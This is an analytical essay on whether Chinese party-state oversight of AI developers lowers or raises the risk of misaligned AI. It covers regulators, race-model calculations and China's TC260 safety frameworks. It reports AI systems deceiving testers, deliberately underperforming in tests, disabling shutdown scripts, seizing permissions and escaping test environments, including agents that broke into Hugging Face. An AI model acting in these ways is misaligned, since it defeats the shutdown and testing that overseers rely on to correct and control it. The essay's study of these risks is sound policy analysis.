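# Does party-state oversight of Chinese AI developers lower or raise the risk of misaligned AI?

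## The question, and how the party-state oversees AI developers

China's leading AI developers are companies, most of them private, that compete hard for users, engineers and chips. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, licenses their products, sets national goals for the industry and can stop a firm outright. People who study AI safety disagree about how this oversight affects the risk that AI systems will act against their makers' intentions. A common explanation of that risk is market competition, in which a firm afraid of losing to its rivals cuts its testing short and releases a system it does not understand. If this explanation is right, the risk should be lower where the state can overrule firms than where it leaves them to compete.

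The question matters to policy in Washington. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown after a run of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing. The usual objection is that China would not slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". That objection depends on a guess about what Beijing can do to its own developers and what it would want to do.

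### Misalignment, loss of control, misuse and anquan

A misaligned AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that developers themselves have reported models that pretended to share human values.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In a brief, partial case between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably the attackers, according to its August 2026 incident report. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the incident as more important than anything Washington and Beijing said that week about whose models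 the world should use.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately causes harm with a system that works as designed. China's commerce ministry warned of misuse in October 2026, saying that hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

Censorship does not fall under any of these headings. A Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan's democracy is doing what its developers built it to do, so the refusal is not a sign of misalignment.

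These distinctions are harder to keep in Chinese policy because one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. A rule on AI anquan may concern a model that deceives its developers, the theft of a model, or a chatbot that criticises the party. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, which the English version translated as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree about catastrophic risks. China Media Project, a research group that studies the party's political language, objected that ten of the seventeen had also helped draft a standard on AI anquan whose list of 31 risks begins with breaches of the "core socialist values", the party's twelve official values. Both readings can be true of the same company. An outsider can learn very little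 from a promise of anquan unless it comes with a named test and a penalty for failing it.

### Who the developers are

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Eight of the Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies with many foreign shareholders, and they fund AI from online shopping, games and search advertising. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is private, and its founders, staff and international investment funds own nearly all of it. The other four are start-ups, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Moonshot, the Beijing firm that makes the Kimi models, is backed by Alibaba, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. MiniMax, from Shanghai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day after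 Z.ai did. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion.

That price is about 600 times revenue, and it makes sense only if sales grow enormously. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. So state oversight has not spared these firms the commercial pressure that is central to the market account of AI risk, and if anything they face more of it than the American firms.

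DeepSeek, the fourth start-up, is funded differently from the others. It took no outside money until 2026, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 percent of it. Its first funding round then raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, with about $3 billion from Liang himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most backers, including Tencent, had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The one exception was the state's national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). But the fund's $150 million comes to about 0.3 percent of the company at that valuation, and Mint's sources said the fund had at one point planned to lead the round.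 Liang seems to have limited the state's formal influence. A later round of nearly $16 billion brought in some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

State institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence publish research and test models for danger. They receive public money and, unlike companies, have no shareholders expecting a return. If commercial pressure makes developers careless, these institutes should be more careful than companies. But companies make China's strongest models.

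### Which bodies supervise them, and what each one wants

No single agency is in charge of overseeing AI developers, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest. It began as a regulator of internet content and between 2020 and 2022 also became the dominant regulator of data and algorithms (Singer and Sheehan 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). Its first concern is still controlling what people read, although its recent publications also mention loss of control over AI. Since issuing rules on generative AI in 2023, the CAC has been slow to issue new binding law. It works instead through TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which updates an AI safety framework every year (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

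The industry ministry, which wants a strong industry, oversees CAICT, a think tank and testing body. CAICT has widened its safety benchmark to cover risks from the most advanced models, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI. CAICT and the state institutes test for things ranging from answers that embarrass China to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest warn that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The planning commission steers investment towards national development goals and leads security reviews of foreign takeovers. The commerce ministry keeps the catalogue of technologies that Chinese firms may not freely export. It drew up the latest additions with the science ministry, which ran AI policy in the years after 2017 and has since lost influence to the CAC.

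The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Its founders described it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Those institutes test models before and after release, but Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA does no testing of its own and imposes no requirements on developers. It is a coalition, centred on Tsinghua University, that represents China abroad and advises the government, though its exact tie to the government is vague. Its members include CAICT and both of the state institutes named above. It also includes people who have worried publicly about catastrophic AI risk for years.

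Under this division of labour, the body most concerned with misalignment has no power over anyone, and every body with real power over a developer has another main job, such as censorship, growth or trade.

### The levers

| Lever | How it works | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A firm files a public AI service with the regulator and passes a security assessment before launch | CAC |
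| Standards | A committee writes the tests that a service must pass in order to register | TC260, under the CAC's guidance |
| Summonses | Officials call in a firm's managers and tell them what to put right, with penalties in the background | CAC and other regulators |
| Party committees | Party members on the staff form a cell that carries party policy into the firm | The party |
| Minority state shares | A state fund buys a small stake and gets a vote or a board seat with it | State investment funds |
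| Public funds and compute | Governments invest, subsidise and provide cheap computing time, and can withhold it | National and local governments |
| Limits on travel | Officials tell founders or researchers not to leave the country | Security authorities |
| Review of foreign deals | Officials examine a sale to a foreign buyer and can undo it | Planning commission, commerce ministry |
| Export licensing | A firm must register certain transfers of technology abroad, and under a draft rule would need a licence | Commerce ministry, with the science ministry |

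Some forms of party-state oversight are much easier to observe than others. The party's constitution calls for a party cell wherever three or more members work, so every large developer has one, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a cell has any say over how a model is trained or when it is released. Small state shareholdings are better documented. In 2021, a state fund with ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and a seat on its board.

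Money may give the party-state more control over firms than either of these. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, has published the argument that Chinese firms follow government priorities because they depend on state resources, and that tighter American chip controls deepen this dependence. On this view, the controls have strengthened Beijing's hold over the firms Washington wants to weaken. The argument is plausible for a start-up short of chips, but weaker for Tencent or Alibaba, which have large profits.

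The Chinese state can clearly overrule a developer. In the crackdown that began in 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing firm Didi straight after it listed in New York. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents. Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review, even though the company had moved to Singapore, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts. But the state acted in these cases because of concerns about market power, data and the loss of technology to a rival, not because a developer's model might be misaligned.

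Beijing's willingness to use these powers also varies. Singer and Sheehan argue that it tightens control when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels behind. After ChatGPT appeared, the CAC proposed in April 2023 that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. Scholars objected in public, Baidu lobbied in private, and the final rules of July 2023 were much softer. The pattern rests on only four periods in eight years, and Singer and Sheehan think it has become harder to read since DeepSeek's breakthrough, because China is now confident about its technology but anxious about its economy. Still, the next big tightening also followed a technological success. Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed observers worldwide in July 2026, and in October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

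The interim register that came with the proposal took effect on 16 October. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days leaves little time for an examination, so for now the register looks more like a way to gather information than an inspection. ChinaTalk reads it the same way.

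Registration with the CAC also leaves a gap, because the 2023 rules cover services that a firm offers to the public in China but not research and development inside the firm. That scope makes sense for controlling what citizens read, but it is poorly suited to misalignment, since a model can do damage before anyone launches it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and a Chinese developer would not have had to register the same test.

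### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

How much this matters depends on what the models can do, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models are about six to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. Tests in 2026 gave similar figures. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its own paper, which is quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Lawfare reports that a joint British and American evaluation placed Kimi K3 about six months behind.

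Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance rather than in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. This can be consistent with the other figures, because when the top models all score near the upper end of a test, a few points can represent months of work.

The real lag is probably a bit longer than Epoch AI's published figure, which dates models by their public release. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this. It also cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, and estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind without American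 models to learn from. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months as chip controls constrain Chinese developers and American firms make their models harder to copy.

Even a nine-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to write and enforce a regulation. If the lag holds, Chinese developers will have agents in the first half of 2027 that are as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

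## Theoretical arguments that state control lowers or raises the risk

Whether the party-state makes an accident with misaligned AI more or less likely depends largely on what developers gain by being careless and what officials gain by stopping that carelessness. Most of the arguments on either side assume that AI development is a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns that assumption into a small mathematical model, which makes several claims about China easier to test.

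### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

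A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others pick.

Suppose that n teams are competing and none knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, the range of possible capabilities. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e measures hostility between teams. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The benefit and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en). When µ and e are both 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five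 teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the risk for two fully hostile teams rises from 50 to 67 percent. Complete ignorance is always safest, but partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge. At e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows every team's. Chinese developers who publish their models are close to the public case, since any rival can download a model and measure its capability.

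The model assumes that teams can move much faster by neglecting safety, which may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing costs about 0.1 percent as much as training a frontier model, or 1 percent including staff time and delay. If all safety work were that cheap, capability would decide the race and the teams would take full precautions without government help. But testing only finds problems, and fixing them, or holding a model back until someone can, may cost far more.

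The model also leaves out the risk from developers that lose the race. A developer that trails can still lose control of the AI it builds, so Chinese safety standards matter even if China never takes the lead.

### A safety floor for every domestic developer

The most direct argument for state control comes from the race model. A firm that slows down alone loses, but the state can hold every firm to the same minimum safety standard. No firm then falls behind its domestic rivals by complying, and the race becomes safer. Armstrong and colleagues, who do not discuss China, suggest agreements that would move teams away from a reckless equilibrium in this way. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan defends Chinese practice on related grounds in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), a China Daily opinion piece that praises quick rules for specific problems over a single comprehensive law.

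Registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gives Beijing a suitable means of overseeing AI developers. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) described China as the first and only country with such a licence.

An example with two developers and illustrative numbers shows the argument's scope. Both developers are fully hostile (e = 1), µ is 1, and neither knows who is more capable. Beijing then imposes a safety floor of 0.8 on every developer in China.

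| Situation | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Both developers are Chinese | 0.8 and 0.8 | 20% |
| One is American and believes that the floor is real | 0.8 and 0.69 | 27% |
| One is American and does not believe it | 0.8 and 0.5 | 43% |
| Both are Chinese, but the floor covers only political content | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |

The safety floor works best when it covers both rivals. An American rival is not bound by it, but still has some reason to be more careful because its competitor is now slower. It raises its own safety from 0.5 to 0.69 and wins 61 percent of races. If it doesn't believe its competitor will keep to the floor, it stays at 0.5 and wins about 75 percent of races, and most of the floor's benefit is lost.

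The floor reduces Beijing's chance of winning from 50 percent to 39 percent, or to about 25 percent if the American developer does not respond. Once the American developer has relaxed, Beijing would do best by quietly lowering the floor to about 0.61. A floor against a foreign rival therefore requires a government that keeps its word even when it would gain from cheating, and probably outsiders who can check.

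The last row is the closest to what Zhang found in 2024. She wrote that China's security assessments concentrated on controlling information and neglected other parts of AI safety. A chatbot can give the approved answer to every question about Tiananmen and be exactly as likely as before to deceive its developers. (The example assumes that political training leaves a model's other behaviour unchanged, which only experiments can settle.)

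In practice, Chinese developers face both domestic and foreign rivals, and are unlikely to be equally hostile to both. Alibaba and ByteDance compete hard for customers, as the 2024 price war showed, but neither would consider the other's success as bad as a catastrophe. The Chinese and US governments may come closer to seeing each other's success that way. If so, a minimum safety standard within China eases the less hostile of the two races.

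### A party that fears what it cannot control

Another argument is that party leaders should want to stop an AI that nobody can control even more than elected politicians would, because the party tolerates no rival centre of power and such an AI would be one. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told CNBC that smarter-than-human AI could weaken the party's hold on China, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI balancing act*. An older column, the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, pointed out that Chinese censors ban supernatural stories for suggesting powers beyond the party's control.

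The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the party another reason to worry. He argues in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that an AI would need to manipulate only one man in a dictatorship, while an AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

In August 2024 The Economist asked whether Xi Jinping was an "AI doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The public evidence is mixed. That month Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes a frustrated Xi who devoted that summer's Central Committee meeting to speeding up technological progress.

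According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi led the Politburo's second study session on AI in April 2025, seven years after the first. Geopolitical Monitor reports that he spoke there of "unprecedented" risks, and also notes the leadership's "whole nation" drive to catch up with the United States. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes his advisers as divided between an influential group that wants to accelerate and sceptics who worry about jobs, safety and wasted money. Xi probably takes the risks seriously, but little in his public record suggests that he would slow Chinese AI down because of them.

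Fear of a disaster would not be enough to ensure caution in any case, since every team in the race model fears one and still cuts its precautions. The teams' behaviour depends on how much worse a disaster would be than a rival's victory. The South China Morning Post column likewise concluded that Beijing must compete "even at the risk of unleashing a power it cannot control".

So the argument works only if Chinese leaders would clearly prefer an AI controlled by Americans to one that nobody controls, which is hard to take for granted. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the party's attitude to technology to the role of science in rescuing China from foreign aggression.

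### The power to stop a firm at once

A dangerous system may have to be stopped within days, but legislatures and courts take months or years. Chinese officials can act without either, so they have a better chance of acting in time. Angela Zhang notes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and that Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store that summer on official orders. In her view, China's earlier action against technology firms was far faster than anything in America or Europe.

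This argument is sound, but it applies only to dangers that officials know about. According to Baidu's founder, whom Zhang cites, companies had introduced 238 large language models in China by January 2024, and only about 40 had approval. The rest may have been research or internal models that were legal without approval, but officials would not have learned about them through the approval process.

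### The state as a racer

The main argument on the other side is that Beijing competes in AI as well as regulating it, and a government is reluctant to slow down an industry that it needs in order to win. China's government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so Angela Huyue Zhang concludes that it lacks a strong commitment to strict rules. In facial recognition, it gave firms the images to train on and then became their biggest customer. Zhang adds that American chip controls made Beijing even less willing to regulate because they intensified the rivalry. Her summary for the University of Cologne, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, also gives a simpler reason, which is that in early 2024 the harms of AI did not yet threaten political stability.

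Much of this also applies to the US government, which buys AI and wants to win the race too. Showing that state control raises the risk therefore requires identifying a pressure that private firms would not feel by themselves. The race model offers a way to describe such a pressure, because safety in the model depends on the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams (e × n), and state control could change both.

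Suppose that five firms with hostility e = 0.5 run a risk of 60 percent. If two governments take over the race and e rises to 1, the risk falls to 50 percent, because the smaller number of teams outweighs the greater hostility. If the race started with only three firms, the same change raises the risk from 33 percent to 50 percent. However, Beijing has not merged its developers into one. If it passes its own hostility on to firms that continue to compete, e rises to 1 while the number of teams stays the same, and the risk for five teams is 80 percent.

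### Regulators without independence and a leader without checks

A safety regulator is useful when it can refuse something that powerful people want. Chinese regulators answer to the same leadership that sets the growth targets, so they are likely to back down when a refusal would threaten growth. Firms also influence regulators. Zhang told The Wire China that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, first proposed Internet Plus, a 2015 national programme that gave companies like Tencent five years of support. Zhang also said that Ma has submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature. Members of elite political families invest in some firms. Academics advise regulators and companies at the same time, and officials take jobs at the firms they used to supervise.

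China's civil nuclear industry suggests that a regulator's independence may matter less than its competence and outside scrutiny. The industry's regulators sit inside party-led ministries, yet by most accounts its safety regulation is a success. The regulators have technical expertise, and international inspectors visit under a treaty. But they oversee a mature technology whose failures engineers understand, which is not yet true of misaligned AI.

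State control may also raise the risk because nobody in China can openly contest Xi's decisions. Any leader can misjudge a new technology, but where courts, opposition parties and newspapers can contest the mistake, somebody may correct it early. Xi's errors may last longer, and they reach every developer at once. If Beijing sets a safety floor using the wrong test, the whole industry trains its models to pass it, whereas competing American developers make different mistakes. However, checks also protect bad decisions, and a court could delay an urgent shutdown. The case against unchecked control is strongest where leaders get poor information, since officials who fear blame may hide bad news.

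### Zhang's *High Wire* and the 2020–2022 crackdown

Angela Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains how one government can be both too lenient and too harsh with its technology firms. She describes a pyramid with the party's leaders at the top, regulators under them, and firms and the public below. She set out the three parts of her account in an interview with Hendrix (*How China Regulates Tech*, 2024).

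- Hierarchy: regulators look up for signals. While the leaders favour an industry, an agency that moves against it risks contradicting them, so it does too little. When the leaders change their minds, agencies hurry to prove their loyalty and enlarge their territory, and they do too much.
- Volatility: policy swings from neglect to crackdown and back to leniency.
- Fragility: the late, heavy intervention does damage that nobody intended. The leaders learn of it slowly, because information gets lost or distorted on its way up.

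The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is her main case. For over a decade, regulators had let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with little scrutiny. The central bank began to tighten its rules for financial technology in 2018, after scandals at two other privately controlled financial groups. It feared it might one day have to rescue Ant. But Ant presented itself as a technology company, which meant lighter rules and a much higher valuation of about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised the regulators in a speech. They reported this to the top leadership, and the authorities stopped Ant's stock market listing two days before the launch.

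Other agencies then joined in. On Christmas Eve the antitrust regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba. The company's shares fell more than 13 percent the next trading day, reducing its market value by over $100 billion. When the record fine came, the shares rose 7 percent because investors had expected worse. The campaign lasted about 18 months and cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*.

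Zhang believes the regulators had real reasons to act, especially against Ant, but achieved little. The big companies kept their positions, investors left and few new competitors appeared. Regulators also became more timid. After a routine draft rule on video games upset the market in December 2023, every agency learned to be extremely careful.

In 2024 Zhang wrote that AI was at the start of the same cycle. Eleven firms had received approval within two weeks of the 2023 rules taking effect, and she knew of no investigation into data violations. She predicted that AI regulation would stay lax "until something really bad happened".

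This pattern is worrying for misalignment because a late correction helps only if the harm is reversible. Regulators can break up a monopoly ten years late, but they may not be able to regain control of an AI system that has copied itself beyond their reach. Her account also gives some support to the other side of the debate, because if Xi signalled clearly that misalignment mattered, agencies would compete to act on it and would probably overdo it.

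The theory relies heavily on one crackdown in one industry. Zhang argues that a lenient period ends with a crisis or a signal from above, while Singer and Sheehan argue that it ends when Beijing regains its confidence. The export controls proposed in October 2026 fit Singer and Sheehan's account better, but they keep technology in the country without making it safer, so they hardly test Zhang's prediction about safety.

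### AI that faithfully serves an authoritarian government

Many people who worry about Chinese AI are worried about state repression rather than misalignment. An AI system that watches citizens, finds dissidents and spreads propaganda exactly as the party wishes is aligned with its operators. Geopolitical Monitor argues that China's AI rules exist mainly to secure this kind of obedience, and that the official phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" largely means loyal to the party.

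*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* suggests that a party with overwhelming technical power might feel secure enough to allow more everyday freedom. The suggestion is tentative because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control once firmly in place.

Better alignment would not reduce the danger of the party having powerful AI, and might increase it by giving the party more dependable tools. So a person can consistently believe that Chinese oversight makes misaligned AI less likely and still not want the party to have powerful AI.

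*China won't win the AI race* (2026) points out that the two dangers also call for opposite policies. Those who mainly fear Chinese dominance see a reason to race, while those who doubt that anyone can control advanced AI see racing as a way to lose everything. The race model treats fear of Chinese dominance as American enmity, so the more Americans fear an AI that obeys the party, the more risk they will accept that their own AI will disobey them.

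### What each side predicts

The two sides expect different behavior from Chinese regulators and developers, but arguments from incentives cannot show how large any of these effects is.

| What to look at | If state control lowers the risk | If state control raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | They cover deception and loss of control, and failure has consequences | They concentrate on political content |
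| A model that is dangerous but politically harmless | Officials delay or stop it | Officials let it through and save their powers for politics, data and trade |
| Fierce competition at home | Firms keep up safety work, because the state demands it of all of them | Firms cut safety work, and the state does not notice or mind |
| A sudden advance by American developers | Safety rules stay in place | Officials relax the rules or push for faster deployment |
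| Accidents | Reports reach Beijing quickly, and rules change | Firms and local officials hide them, and Beijing acts late |
| Comparison with similar developers abroad | Chinese developers test at least as thoroughly | Chinese developers test less, even allowing for smaller budgets |

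## What Chinese official documents say about loss of control

In September 2024, Chinese officials began to describe in writing the loss of control (*shikong*) that AI developers must avoid. Their descriptions have become more concrete since then, but very few of the documents bind companies, and the one that clearly does is about research ethics in general.

| Text | Date | Does it bind developers? | Who checks |
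|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | Nobody has to, but regulators can use it as a yardstick |
| Xi Jinping's statements | April 2025 and July 2026 | Not in law, but officials look to them for direction | The party, within its own ranks |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | No, it describes what the state will do | Nobody outside the government |
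| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Yes | A committee inside the firm or an outside centre, plus experts for some high-risk projects |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Not by itself | The ministries behind it, through later rules and standards |
| Warning by a CAC official | 1 September 2026 | No | Nobody |
| Mandatory standard for AI agents | In drafting | Yes, once it is in force | Depends on the final text |
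| General AI law | Scholars' drafts only | No | Nobody |

### Three frameworks in three years

The fullest official treatment of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 publishes every September during China's Cybersecurity Week. TC260 described version 1.0 as "technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that version 2.0 is not binding either. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is also not binding. He called it a yardstick that regulators can measure a company against, and thought customers would also trust firms more if they followed it.

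| Behaviour | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and power-seeking | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and AI might escape human control |
| Self-improvement | Not in the scenario | A leap, with no stated mechanism | AI already shows signs of improving itself |
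| Deception in tests | Not in the scenario | Not in the scenario | Some models have reportedly hidden their abilities and actions |
| Shutdown | Not in the scenario | Emergency switches, as a remedy | Some models have reportedly disabled the shutdown script |

The first two versions of TC260's framework treat loss of control as a future possibility. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the wording. In 2024, TC260 did not rule out that AI might one day become self-aware, acquire resources and power, and compete with people for control. In 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence that exceeds expectations, as Jiang reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025).

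TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes much of this as already happening. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI "already" shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun their control. Under the heading "behaviour departs from expectations", the framework describes a model that breaks rules to finish a task, takes permissions nobody gave it, deceives its testers or refuses a user's instructions. This description is very close to the usual definition of misalignment and does not require the model to be self-aware.

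TC260 then gives examples, which it attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and entered real outside systems. This last example fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, although TC260 names no company.

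In version 2.0, TC260 recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both depend on the switch working when someone presses it, and the shutdown cases suggest it may not. TC260 now accepts that models may evade human intervention and that their behaviour casts doubt on safety tests. The second point affects Chinese oversight in general, because registration, standards and outside evaluation all rely on testing, and passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell when it is being tested.

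TC260 also classifies the new examples more usefully than the old scenario. It sorts risks into "inherent" risks in the technology, "application" risks from its use, and "secondary" risks to society. It lists deception and disobedience as inherent risks of a model, alongside false answers and weak security. Escape from human control is still listed as a secondary risk, alongside effects on culture and the environment. A developer can test its own model for an inherent fault, and a regulator can blame the developer for missing one, but nobody in particular is responsible for a secondary risk.

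### The principle, the grading and the agent framework

Version 2.0 introduced a governance principle that TC260 calls "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor, explained it as a guard against runaway AI that could threaten human survival, according to Jiang. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Both wrote their commentaries to accompany an official release, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, but the commentaries do show how informed Chinese readers understood the phrase.

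In version 3.0, TC260 applies the principle to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control. An appendix first published with version 2.0 adds that people should make the final decision at critical stages.

TC260 proposes to grade AI systems on how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely, and to match countermeasures to the grade. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that version 3.0 has five grades, with detailed rules to follow for each industry. This approach suits a hospital or a bank, where the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. It is less suited to a developer's own laboratory because two of the three criteria concern use, so a very capable agent that only a few researchers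 run could get a lower grade than its abilities deserve.

The agent framework, another appendix, covers an agent from its creation to its removal. According to OhmyNews, the operator gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. A person must approve high-risk actions. When the operator retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

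These controls differ in how much they depend on the model behaving well. Narrow permissions limit the damage a misaligned agent can do, provided it cannot bypass them. Human approval is weaker, because the person usually judges an action by the agent's own report, and TC260's own examples include models that conceal what they did. Still, a company that followed the whole framework would probably be safer than one that did not. The framework also has a chapter of advice on research and development, which the 2023 registration rules do not cover.

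### What else is on the list

TC260 lists loss of control alongside many very different risks. According to OhmyNews, the risks in version 3.0 include illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

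In clause 2.1.4(c), TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, the same category as a model that deceives its testers. It warns that certain countries use these controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. A sudden loss of chips or software could disrupt an AI service, but it is unrelated to how a model behaves. Under this classification, a ministry that pays for Chinese chips can claim that it is improving AI anquan.

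TC260 uses the word "alignment" in two senses. In the sense that matters here, it writes that poor alignment training can leave a model without a firm grasp of safety rules. It also writes that false or biased training data can harm a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information. In China, that includes forbidden political content, which is the subject of the state's strictest AI standards. A developer could therefore report better alignment after improving its censorship.

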